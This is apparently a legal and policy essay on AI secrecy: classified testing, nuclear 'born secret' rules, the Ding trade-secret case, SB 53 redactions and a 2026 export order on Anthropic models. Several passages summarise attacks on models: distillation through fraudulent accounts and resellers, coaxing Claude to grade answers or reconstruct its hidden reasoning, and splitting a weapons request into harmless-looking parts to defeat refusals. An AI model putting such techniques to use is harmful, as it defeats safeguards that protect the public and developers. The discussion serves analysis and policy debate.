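In 2026 the government extended classified testing to hacking. Under a voluntary framework, developers can submit models up to 30 days before release, and officials measure their cyber abilities against a classified benchmark, according to Techdirt. The White House has not published its criteria or said which models it will cover. AI safety advocates criticised the secrecy, according to Semafor. Its columnist agreed that nobody approves medicines or tests cars by secret methods, but thought the government had little to hide yet because the methods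 were so undeveloped.

Secrecy is easier to justify for the list of nuclear warning signs than for a whole testing programme. Publishing the list would create an attention hazard, because weapon builders could see which subjects the government thinks matter most. The government could publish which models it tests and who reviews the results without revealing such information.

### Can a model's answer be Restricted Data?

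A model's answer could be Restricted Data under the wording of the Atomic Energy Act, because the Act's definition does not depend on who produced the information. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret". Zhang and Henderson, in *AI “Born Secret”?*, argue that the term applies to an answer with instructions for a nuclear bomb, even if the model drew only on public sources.

They rely on several precedents involving people. In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed a nuclear weapon on paper from public information, and the government classified the work. The government has also classified private industrial research. Secrecy News, a newsletter on government secrecy, first described a uranium enrichment process called SILEX as the only such case, then published a correction after an Energy Department official recalled at least one other.

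The closest court case is *United States v. The Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and government employees and written an article on the hydrogen bomb for the magazine *The Progressive*. The government conceded that the underlying science was public, but argued that nobody had disclosed certain concepts together before. A federal judge reluctantly blocked publication. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published a letter on the same subject, so the higher courts never settled the matter.

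A language model does something similar to what Morland did, but much faster and for anyone who asks. Zhang and Henderson conclude that a model that produced such an answer would have a high chance of incurring liability under the Act. This seems too confident, because one trial judge's temporary order does not bind other courts. The Act also requires prosecutors to show that someone communicated the data intending to injure the United States, or with reason to believe that others would use it to do so.

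A model has no intent in the legal sense, so a court would have to look at the intent of the people who made or used it. Zhang and Henderson point out that the judge in the *Progressive* case more or less assumed the publisher had reason to expect harm once the government had shown the article was dangerous. A court could treat an AI company the same way and use the company's own warnings as evidence. Anthropic, for example, wrote in October 2024 that models were substantially closer to posing real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. If such statements increase a company's liability, companies will have a reason to stop making them, which would leave the public worse informed.

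A criminal prosecutor would have to prove the developer's state of mind beyond reasonable doubt, and a company that had built a filter with the government's help would have a good defense. But the Act also lets the attorney general seek an injunction against anyone "about to" break it, as the government did in the *Progressive* case, and the Energy Department can subpoena a developer to examine a model's outputs. These powers probably matter more in practice than the threat of prison, because the government could use them before a model's release.

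Zhang and Henderson distinguish between closed and open models. If the developer of a closed model keeps the weights and can filter the answers, perhaps only a dangerous answer is Restricted Data. If an open model's weights contain nuclear information that the public could retrieve, the weights, or the part that holds the information, might be born secret. Nobody has tested this in court, and it would be hard to identify which of a model's billions of weights hold a particular fact.

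Publishing model weights has different effects under export controls and the Atomic Energy Act. Under the abandoned 2025 export rule, a developer could exempt its weights from control by publishing them. If the same weights contained Restricted Data, the data would remain classified after publication, and publishing them might itself be a crime. A small developer could easily check the export rules and overlook the Atomic Energy Act.

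Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish thresholds for when a model raises these questions, and to set up a process that developers without contacts in Washington can use. They also want it to examine open models and AI systems that can do research on their own and so might reconstruct a secret missing from their training data. They think federal law may already override state rules on nuclear information, such as part of SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill that never became law.

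They also doubt that restricting information is the right approach if ordinary people get models that can reconstruct nuclear secrets, and suggest intervening further downstream. Phillips made a similar argument in the 1970s: if a below-average physics student could design a bomb, the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium.

### Andreessen's account of a plan to classify mathematics

The Atomic Energy Act applies to AI only where a model deals with nuclear matters. In July 2024 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen said on a podcast with his business partner Ben Horowitz that Biden administration officials had talked of going much further. Fortune (2024) reported what he called a verbatim quotation, in which the officials supposedly said that the government classified whole areas of physics in the nuclear era, that the research vanished, and that the government could do the same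 to "any area of math that we think is leading in a bad direction".

Andreessen told the story again that December and called the meetings "absolutely horrifying", according to TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), which cautioned that others in the meeting might recall it differently. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quoted the two investors as saying they had met officials including Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, and Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary. Techdirt argued that the pair had really wanted access and power, which may be true but doesn't show whether an official made the remark.

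Horowitz's version, in AWG's *A Conversation with Ben Horowitz* (2026), is milder. Horowitz told a White House official that AI is mathematics, so regulating models means outlawing some mathematics. The official replied, "Yes, we can do that", and said the government had done it with nuclear physics in the 1940s. In this version the official was answering an investor's argument about the limits of government power, not announcing a plan.

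In early 2026 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, responded "True" to a video of Andreessen's remarks, according to the conservative media group MRC Free Speech America (2026). His response adds little evidence, because he did not work for the Biden administration. The two investors' accounts agree well enough that somebody probably did make the comparison with nuclear physics.

Whoever made the claim was wrong about the law at the time and exaggerated the history. The 2009 executive order covered only government information and the Atomic Energy Act only nuclear data, so an official could not have used either to classify a private company's linear algebra. Physicists had openly published the basic science of the bomb for decades before the war, and it stayed public.

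### What the Constitution would allow

Congress could pass a new law classifying AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examined how American courts might treat such a law. They compared classification with licensing, under which a company would need government approval to train or release certain models. They call classification a sound policy for restricting dangerous AI, but do not specifically endorse giving it priority. Scher works at MIRI, the institute that began keeping its own research private in 2018.

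The main constitutional obstacle is the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Courts presume that a "prior restraint", a government order that forbids publication in advance, is unconstitutional. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the government could not stop the *New York Times* from publishing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher explain that to get such an order, the government must show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people.

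Classifying a paper does not by itself meet that standard. If a researcher refused to withhold the paper, the government would have to go to court to block publication, and would need hard evidence of the danger. It had such evidence for the hydrogen bomb. Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no precedent clearly lets the government restrain speech because of a speculative risk, even a risk to human survival. The government would find it especially hard to justify suppressing a new training method, because other people would need to do a great deal of work before the method hurt anyone.

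The strength of the protection would probably depend on what the government tried to restrict. In *Bernstein v. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an encryption program, courts treated source code as speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms for the same reason, but not weights, which nobody reads and which serve only as instructions to a machine. If they are right, the government would find it easier to restrict a finished model than the paper that explains how to build one. Academic research would probably get more protection than corporate research.

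For this reason, licensing is easier to defend than classification. Courts accept licences that affect speech if the standards are clear, decisions are prompt, a judge can review them, and the government has to justify a refusal. They apply a more lenient test to requirements aimed at what a model does, regardless of its message. A law that required a filter for weapon instructions might count as a restriction on content, which must be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. But the Supreme Court has accepted national security as a compelling interest without requiring proof of an imminent attack. The question doesn't arise for Anthropic's filter because the company adopted it voluntarily.

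Congress would also have to grant the power explicitly, because the Supreme Court no longer lets agencies use vague or old statutes to claim authority over major economic questions. The 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, but Mark and Scher judged the act too risky a basis because its purpose is to secure supplies. Even with a new law, an agency's rules could take seven or eight months of review and public comment, not counting the time to write them. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure, which would also remove some of the usual checks on a new power to suppress research.

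### Would classifying AI research work?

The best historical argument for secrecy predates the Atomic Energy Act. In 1940, physicists led by Leo Szilard withheld several papers from publication, including a measurement of a reactor material. German scientists measured the same material, got the wrong answer and turned to a much scarcer one, which they never got enough of. Withholding the papers may have set Germany's work back by years.

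A classification law would put every American laboratory under the same rule, so a laboratory that withheld a dangerous result would not lose out to a domestic rival that published it. The law might also make safety researchers more willing to share hazardous results with one another, if they had clearances and a secure place to do so.

The nuclear precedent is less encouraging about how long this would last. Horowitz pointed out that the Soviet Union obtained the design of the American bomb despite the secrecy. He also wondered whether classification had slowed fundamental physics since the 1940s, but offered no evidence. Mark and Scher note that no terrorist group is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon, and suggest that secrecy may have helped indirectly. Control of plutonium and enriched uranium probably helped more, since a group can't build a bomb without one of these materials,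 even with a perfect design.

AI research would be harder to keep secret than nuclear weapons research. Mark and Scher expect the physical barriers to developing AI to be much lower, and anyone can send a paper around the world from a laptop. In 2023 Jack Teixeira, an American guardsman, leaked Top Secret assessments of the war in Ukraine through Discord, a chat service. Prosecuting a leak can reveal more secrets in court, so officials often deal with leaks informally.

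People also draw opposite lessons from the Act. The National Interest (2025) published an argument that the Act's 1954 revision is a good model for AI because it gave the country central rules that encouraged business. Under that revision, scientists could share more nuclear research with industry, and officials were told to permit and encourage the exchange of ideas that science depends on. If Congress copied it faithfully, it would have to open up a good deal of AI research as well as restrict some.

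The hardest part would be defining what the law covers. Congress could define Restricted Data fairly precisely because only a few activities involve atomic weapons or the materials for them, but the same training method can improve both a translation program and a system that attacks computer networks. A law limited to methods for making models help with weapons would be the most likely to survive a court challenge, but it would leave out most of the general advances in algorithms, which Mark and Scher compare to nuclear science.

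## Trade secrets in AI: a prosecution, model copying and redacted safety reports

Officials cannot classify most of the AI research that American companies fund themselves, so the companies protect it as trade secrets. Between 2024 and 2026, prosecutors, AI companies and security agencies came to describe the loss of such secrets as a threat to the country. California also passed a law that lets AI companies redact their published safety documents to protect trade secrets or public safety.

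### United States v. Ding

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google in 2019 and worked on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the Justice Department's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he began copying confidential files in May 2022 and took more than 1,000 of them over the next year. He pasted the contents into the Notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid immediate detection.

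The files described how Google builds and runs the supercomputers that train its AI models. They covered the design of its own AI chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) explained that some of the chip blueprints were meant to give Google an edge over Amazon and Microsoft and make it less dependent on the chipmaker Nvidia.

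Less than a month after the first upload, a Chinese startup called Rongshu offered to make Ding its chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. By May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology. That November he sent a company chat group a document saying that they had experience with Google's platform and "just need to replicate and upgrade it". He did not tell Google about either company.

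Google noticed another upload in December 2023. Ding told its investigator that he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google then learned that he had appeared at a Beijing investor conference as Zhisuan's chief executive. Google's security footage also showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office door on days when Ding was in China.

Prosecutors charged Ding with two offences under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) compares them.

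| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Who must the thief intend to benefit? | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent of one (knowing that it will benefit is enough) |
| Must the thief intend or expect to injure the owner? | Yes | No |
| Must the secret relate to a product or service in commerce? | Yes | No |
| Longest prison term for each count | 10 years | 15 years |
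| Standard maximum fine for a person | $250,000 | $5 million |

Neither offence requires the information to be dangerous. Someone who stole a paint formula on behalf of a foreign ministry could be guilty of economic espionage, because the Act uses the same definition of a trade secret for both offences, according to the text reproduced by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

In a prosecution for theft of trade secrets, the defendant's intentions matter more than the results, and the government does not have to show that the owner lost anything or that anyone else gained. This weakened one of Ding's main defences. His lawyer told the jury that Ding had never used the documents, passed them on or tried to sell them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). The defence also disputed that the documents were trade secrets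 at all. But according to the indictment, Google protected them with guards, badge readers, network logs and confidentiality agreements, and let only employees whose jobs related to the material see it.

The indictment sorted the material into seven categories and charged Ding with one count of each offence per category. In January 2026, after an 11-day trial, a jury in San Francisco convicted him on all 14 counts. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* quotes an FBI official who called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. Other officials said that Ding had put American technological leadership, competitiveness and national security at risk. The only harm they said the designs could do was to strengthen a rival, which in Bostrom's terms is an enemy hazard or a competitiveness hazard.

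Prosecutors did not charge Ding with an export offence. If exporting the designs to China had required a licence, giving Ding access to them at work might also have required one, as a deemed export, unless he was a permanent resident.

The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria had rejected Ding's argument that the charges required a foreign government to have sponsored the theft, Courthouse News reported. Prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government, and most of their evidence for this came from late 2023. Ding had cited China's AI policies to potential investors and applied to a government-sponsored talent programme in Shanghai, promising to help China reach an international level of computing power. But he had done most of the copying by spring 2023. Chhabria said it was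 "very hard" to infer what Ding intended in April from what he did in September or October, according to Courthouse News.

On 20 August 2026 Chhabria acquitted Ding on all seven espionage counts and upheld the seven theft convictions. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) quotes him as finding that Ding had at most developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the end of 2023. The distinction between intending to make money off a government and intending to benefit it is a fine one, since a government that buys a good computer presumably benefits from it. The judge's point about when the intent developed is stronger. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* reports that he also described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble".

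The seven remaining counts carried a combined maximum of 70 years in prison. On 1 September Chhabria sentenced Ding to a year minus one day, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. The fine was $2,500 according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026), but $25,000 according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Ding is appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

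Despite the acquittal, the government still treated the theft as a matter of foreign policy. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing startup investor that had accepted Zhisuan into its programme. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says the sanctions rest on a 2023 law that covers foreigners who take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. The law can apply even if no foreign government was involved. Americans may no longer invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt.

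### Copying a model through its answers

Ding took files, but a competitor can copy some of a model's abilities without taking any, through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. AI companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its model Claude. It reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot and more than 150,000, about 1% of the total, to DeepSeek, the best known of the three.

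The simplest way to copy a model is to send it a large number of questions and train another model to give the same answers. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used two more elaborate methods. It had Claude grade answers against a marking scheme, so it could use the grades as rewards when training its own model. It also gave Claude finished answers and asked for the reasoning that might have led to them, which produces examples of step-by-step thinking.

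Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China. It said the companies got around this through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of ordinary customers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

Anthropic was highly confident that it had identified the right companies. It cited internet addresses, data attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. The announcement does not reproduce this evidence, so outsiders cannot check the figures.

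### Why trade secret law fits answers poorly

The main difficulty for a trade secret claim is identifying the secret. Anthropic's weights and training methods are probably trade secrets, but a distiller sees only the model's answers. Anyone in a permitted country can buy those answers from Anthropic, so it is hard to argue that the company keeps them secret.

A company accused of distillation could also argue that it only reverse engineered the model, which is lawful. Anthropic's best reply would be that the Act counts misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a secret, and that opening thousands of accounts under false pretences is misrepresentation. This is a strong argument that the companies got the answers improperly, but it succeeds only if the answers were secret.

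Suppose a company in France buys 100,000 answers under its own name and trains a competing model on them. It may have broken its contract, but it has not lied to anyone. A second company buys the same answers under false names. It has behaved worse, but it has learned only what the first company learned openly. If the answers were not a trade secret when the first company bought them, the second company's use of false names does not make them one.

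Large collections of a model's answers, and the model's hidden reasoning, come closer to being trade secrets. The Act covers compilations, so a company could argue that millions of answers chosen to map a model's abilities are valuable together even though each one is for sale. The company would have to explain why a collection it never assembled is its secret. Reasoning that the developer hides from customers is a better candidate. Anthropic said that Moonshot had tried to extract and reconstruct Claude's reasoning, and deceiving a model's owner to get something the owner doesn't sell looks more like theft.

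Even a good claim might be hard to enforce. The Act applies to foreigners' conduct abroad only if someone committed an act in the United States that furthered the offence. A request to an American server might qualify, but an American court would then have to collect from a company in China. In its announcement, Anthropic cited violations of its terms of service and regional restrictions but did not mention trade secrets. In covering the allegations, Fortune (2026) described training on other models' output as standard practice in the industry.

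### How copying became a security issue

Anthropic presented the copying mainly as a danger to national security. It argued that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, such as those against using it to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Foreign governments could use such models for military purposes, and if the copier published the weights, the abilities would spread beyond any government's control. Anthropic added that copying undermines export controls on chips, an argument the US government also adopted.

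The claim about safeguards is plausible, because the three companies mostly collected answers about coding, using software tools and carrying out long tasks. A model trained on those would see few examples of Claude refusing a dangerous request. But a Chinese company that built an equally capable model by itself, with no safeguards, would create the same danger. Copying adds to the risk mainly by making such models cheaper and available sooner. Anthropic would also be unlikely to accept the copying even if MiniMax reproduced every safeguard perfectly, because MiniMax would still be selling a rival product built on Anthropic's work.

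The public danger and the commercial loss are therefore both real, but they call for different remedies. If missing safeguards are the problem, the government should care about any powerful model that lacks them, including American ones. A dispute over the money competitors save is a commercial one.

In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, adopted much of Anthropic's view. Their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to Anthropic's three. The agencies said the six had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) from several American companies' models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

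The agencies issued this as a cybersecurity advisory, a format they commonly use to warn about hacking. It calls the distillation "malicious" and recommends ways to reduce it. Some of the conduct it describes is ordinary commercial behavior, such as buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers. Its summary identifies the harm as being to "U.S. technological leadership" and the wrong as a breach of the companies' terms of use, rather than the theft of files that the title and the agencies' names might suggest.

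China's Commerce Ministry replied the next day that the accusations had no legal basis and that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation. The state-run Global Times reported the statement in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). The ministry has a point about the law, at least on trade secrets. But it describes distillation as a neutral technique without addressing the use of false accounts, which is not normal commercial practice.

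It is also unclear how much Chinese developers depend on copying. The agencies called distillation the core of the six companies' development strategy. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) noted in October that Anthropic had attributed campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, but that neither Anthropic's figures nor the agencies' measured how much distillation contributed to Chinese AI as a whole. According to Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026), the practice was broadening by November and could undercut American limits on chip sales.

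### Redactions under California's SB 53

Companies also use trade secrecy to limit what they publish about safety. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to publish a report when they release a new model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The largest developers must also publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks.

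Developers may redact these documents where this is necessary for one of five reasons:

- to protect their trade secrets
- to protect their cybersecurity
- to protect public safety
- to protect the national security of the United States
- to comply with federal or state law.

A developer that redacts text must say in the published version what kind of information it removed and why, as far as the reasons for redacting allow. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years.

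The clause lists most of the grounds for restricting knowledge in one sentence. Public safety covers the more serious information hazards, and compliance with the law covers classified information, Restricted Data and export-controlled technology. The clause lists national security separately from legal compliance, so a developer can apparently cite it for text that no official has classified or could classify. The developer is the first to decide whether any of the grounds applies. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation from the largest developers, but would need some reason to suspect a redaction before asking what text it removed.

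SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the clause binds developers unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it.

### Redactions in evaluators' reports

In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the companies and publish their own findings. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

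OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) covers four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They also publish independently, each within a scope agreed in advance. OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Anthropic's terms for METR seem to bind the company more strictly than OpenAI's terms do. "Confidential" can cover anything a company has chosen not to make public, including an embarrassing test result with no value to a competitor, so much depends on how OpenAI uses its power over confidential material. But OpenAI's terms apply to four organisations, while Anthropic gives its best terms to one.

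Both arrangements have an advantage over SB 53, because someone outside the company has read the passage the developer redacts from an evaluator's report and can object if the cut changes the conclusion. Under SB 53 the developer redacts its own report, and the public has only the developer's description of what is missing.

### An invented example: how a model learned to refuse

In an invented safety report, one paragraph explains how a company trained its model to refuse questions about weapons. The company generated 40,000 artificial questions using its own method and trained the model to decline them. It then tested the model on 2,000 new questions, and the model refused 1,940 (97%). Most of the 60 failures happened when the tester split a request into several harmless-looking parts. The company replaces the whole paragraph with a statement that it has withheld details of safety training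 to protect trade secrets and public safety.

The grounds for redaction differ from sentence to sentence. The method for generating questions could be a trade secret if competitors don't know it and would save money by using it. Public safety is a less obvious reason to withhold it, because a person trying to build a weapon gains little from knowing how the company wrote its training questions. The sentence about splitting requests has some commercial value, but the better reason to remove it is that it shows people how to defeat the safeguard. If the company had based its questions on the government's list of nuclear warning signs, it might also have to withhold some details for reasons of national security or law.

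The 97% figure is the hardest to justify removing. An attacker learns almost nothing from it. A competitor might like to know it, but removing it would mostly spare the company an unfavorable comparison, and avoiding bad publicity is not the kind of economic value that makes information a trade secret.

Suppose a second company has copied its training method from a published paper, and its model refuses only 1,200 of the 2,000 questions, or 60%. The company removes its paragraph and prints the same explanation. Its claim to a trade secret is false, and it has hidden a serious weakness, but a reader comparing the two reports sees no difference. Once both models were on sale, an outsider could put weapons questions to them and count the refusals. This test would expose the second company's poor result but not its false claim about the method. It also would not work for a model used only internally.

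Labelling each redaction separately would help a good deal. The first company could remove its method as a trade secret and the splitting technique for public safety, and leave the test results in place. SB 53 arguably requires this already, because a redaction has to be necessary. A less scrupulous company could simply write a vague paragraph in the first place, because the duty to explain applies only to text that the company removes.

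### The dispute over confidentiality

Companies have good reasons to keep some safety work confidential. A method for making a model reliable can be as valuable to a competitor as one for making it more capable. Details of defences also help the people they are meant to stop. MiniMax adapted to a new model within a day, and the three security agencies say that Chinese companies test the answers they receive for signs of countermeasures. A developer that published exactly how it detects distillation would probably have to replace its detector soon. Companies may also show evaluators more if they trust that their secrets will stay confidential.

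Critics of this secrecy fear that companies will use it to hide weak safety work, and the definition of a trade secret gives them reason to. Failed experiments can qualify, so a company could claim, perhaps correctly, that a long list of safety methods that didn't work is a valuable secret. The same list might show that the company had no working method when it released its model. At first, only the company knows whether a redaction conceals a valuable secret or the lack of a working method, and the company with the weakest safety work has the most to gain from a broad reading of the rule.

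The two positions are easier to reconcile for evaluators than for the public. The owner of a trade secret doesn't have to hide it from everyone. The Congressional Research Service cites a case about Goodyear's tyre machines, in which a federal appeals court said that a company need not hide machines from its own employees and suppliers who need them for their work. By the same reasoning, a developer can show its full safety record to an evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement and still sue anyone who steals it. Trade secrecy is therefore a poor reason to refuse an evaluator access, though it is a reason to redact the published report.

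Under the Act, a person is also not liable for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers that omit this immunity from confidentiality agreements cannot later claim certain extra damages from an employee. An engineer who believed that the second company's redaction was unlawful could take the missing paragraph to the attorney general. The immunity doesn't cover disclosures to journalists or reports of poor safety work that breaks no law. SB 53 separately forbids developers to retaliate against safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, but a 60% refusal rate would not necessarily be such a danger.

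## The June 2026 export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The department acted on national security grounds under export law, which the government had never before used to take an AI model off the market. Four months earlier, Anthropic had warned that Chinese copying of Claude endangered national security.

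### The 18 days

Anthropic and the government were already at odds. In March the Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk after it sought limits on how the armed forces could use its models, and Anthropic had sued. Still, the company wanted more regulation of AI. On 10 June its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for mandatory outside testing of powerful models, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook*. He also wanted the government to have the power to block models that posed unacceptable risks.

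Two days later, at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for every customer the same day.

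According to Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, the order came at the end of a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards and Amazon's chief executive told the Treasury secretary about it. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, but also competes with it.

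Lutnick's letter did not explain the security concern in detail. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises a fuller account from David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser. Sacks said that a partner trusted by both the government and Anthropic had demonstrated a serious weakness, and that officials had asked Anthropic to fix it or withdraw the model. In his account, they issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort, after Anthropic refused.

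Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the weakness as narrow and the results as minor. Anthropic said other companies' public models could do the same things. It did not believe anyone could yet make safeguards perfect, so it tried to make them difficult to defeat, monitored use, and kept customers' data for 30 days to investigate attacks. Anthropic argued that if the government recalled every model with a weakness of this size, the leading companies could release almost nothing new. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process based on statute, with clear rules and technical evidence.

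Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, because neither side has published enough evidence. Both also had other reasons for their positions. Anthropic had a product to sell, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, celebrated the order as proof he had been right to break with the company. But on 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request, which weakened the suspicion that officials only wanted to punish Anthropic.

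On the same day, Lutnick eased the order for Mythos 5 in a second letter, which Reddie (2026) quotes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*. He dropped the licence requirement for listed "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the order. Anthropic had released it to the general public, so a list of approved users would have been much harder to draw up.

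*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department withdrew the whole order on 30 June after reviewing the security concerns. Users began to regain access to Fable 5 that day or the next.

### How the order worked

The first letter was an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses to tell one company confidentially that it now needs a licence for something. Such letters take effect at once, without the public notice and comment usual for a new regulation. BIS had used them to stop sales of advanced chips to China. The public could read this one only because Bloomberg published it on 16 June.

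The department's control list had no suitable entry. The abandoned AI Diffusion Rule would have added one, ECCN 4E091, but that entry covered only model weights, not remote use. The letter therefore went further than a rule the same administration had rejected for stifling innovation.

Lutnick relied on two provisions. One in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22 of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users, or serve military-intelligence purposes, in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela.

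The rule on military intelligence fits a worldwide ban poorly. It depends on who will receive an item, in which country and for what purpose, whereas the order applied equally to a contract lawyer in Toronto and an intelligence officer in Moscow. The letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) grants that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls it unprecedented to require a licence for every foreign person, regardless of country or use.

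The government could reply that intelligence officers don't sign up under their own names. Chinese companies had already used resellers and false accounts to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, so an account in Toronto proves little about who is using it. But the same is true of accounts in the United States, and the order did not restrict Americans.

Even if it had a suitable provision, the government would still have to show that the models were items the regulations cover and that letting someone use one is an export. According to Mayer Brown, BIS had never before treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter named no such item. BIS might answer that a model is also software, which the regulations cover separately.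 But that argument would not extend to foreign users inside the United States, because the deemed-export rule applies only to technology and source code.

### Does answering a prompt release technology?

When someone sends a question to Fable 5, the weights stay on a server and the user receives an answer. If the user is a foreign person in the United States, the exchange is a deemed export only if it "releases" technology or source code. If the user is abroad, the government has to explain what was exported, because the model stayed in the country.

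The Harvard Law Review essay calls it a stretch to treat this exchange as a release of the model. In a 2016 rule, BIS explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology, and that even seeing an item briefly may not be one. Someone who chats with Fable 5 never sees its weights, architecture or source code.

BIS had also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. Mayer Brown cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, that companies have widely relied on and that are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to the remote use of controlled technology. This suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked this power, though Congress sometimes legislates just to remove a doubt.

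The essay predicts that the government will argue that access to a model's answers amounts to access to the technology, because competitors can copy a model through distillation. In response, the essay compares the answers to object code, the form of a program that machines run. An engineer can reconstruct source code from object code, slowly and imperfectly, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. If the possibility of reconstruction doesn't make object code a release, it is hard to see why it should make a model's answers one.

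This is a good argument, though a court might note that BIS wrote an exception for object code but not for answers. Distillation also takes a very large number of answers, so the risk could justify limits on heavy or suspicious use but is a poor reason to stop a paralegal from asking one question.

The essay is less convincing when it suggests that the exclusion for published software gave Anthropic a plausible exemption. Hundreds of millions of people could use Fable 5 without being able to obtain a copy. The exclusion would have fitted better if Anthropic had posted the weights for anyone to download.

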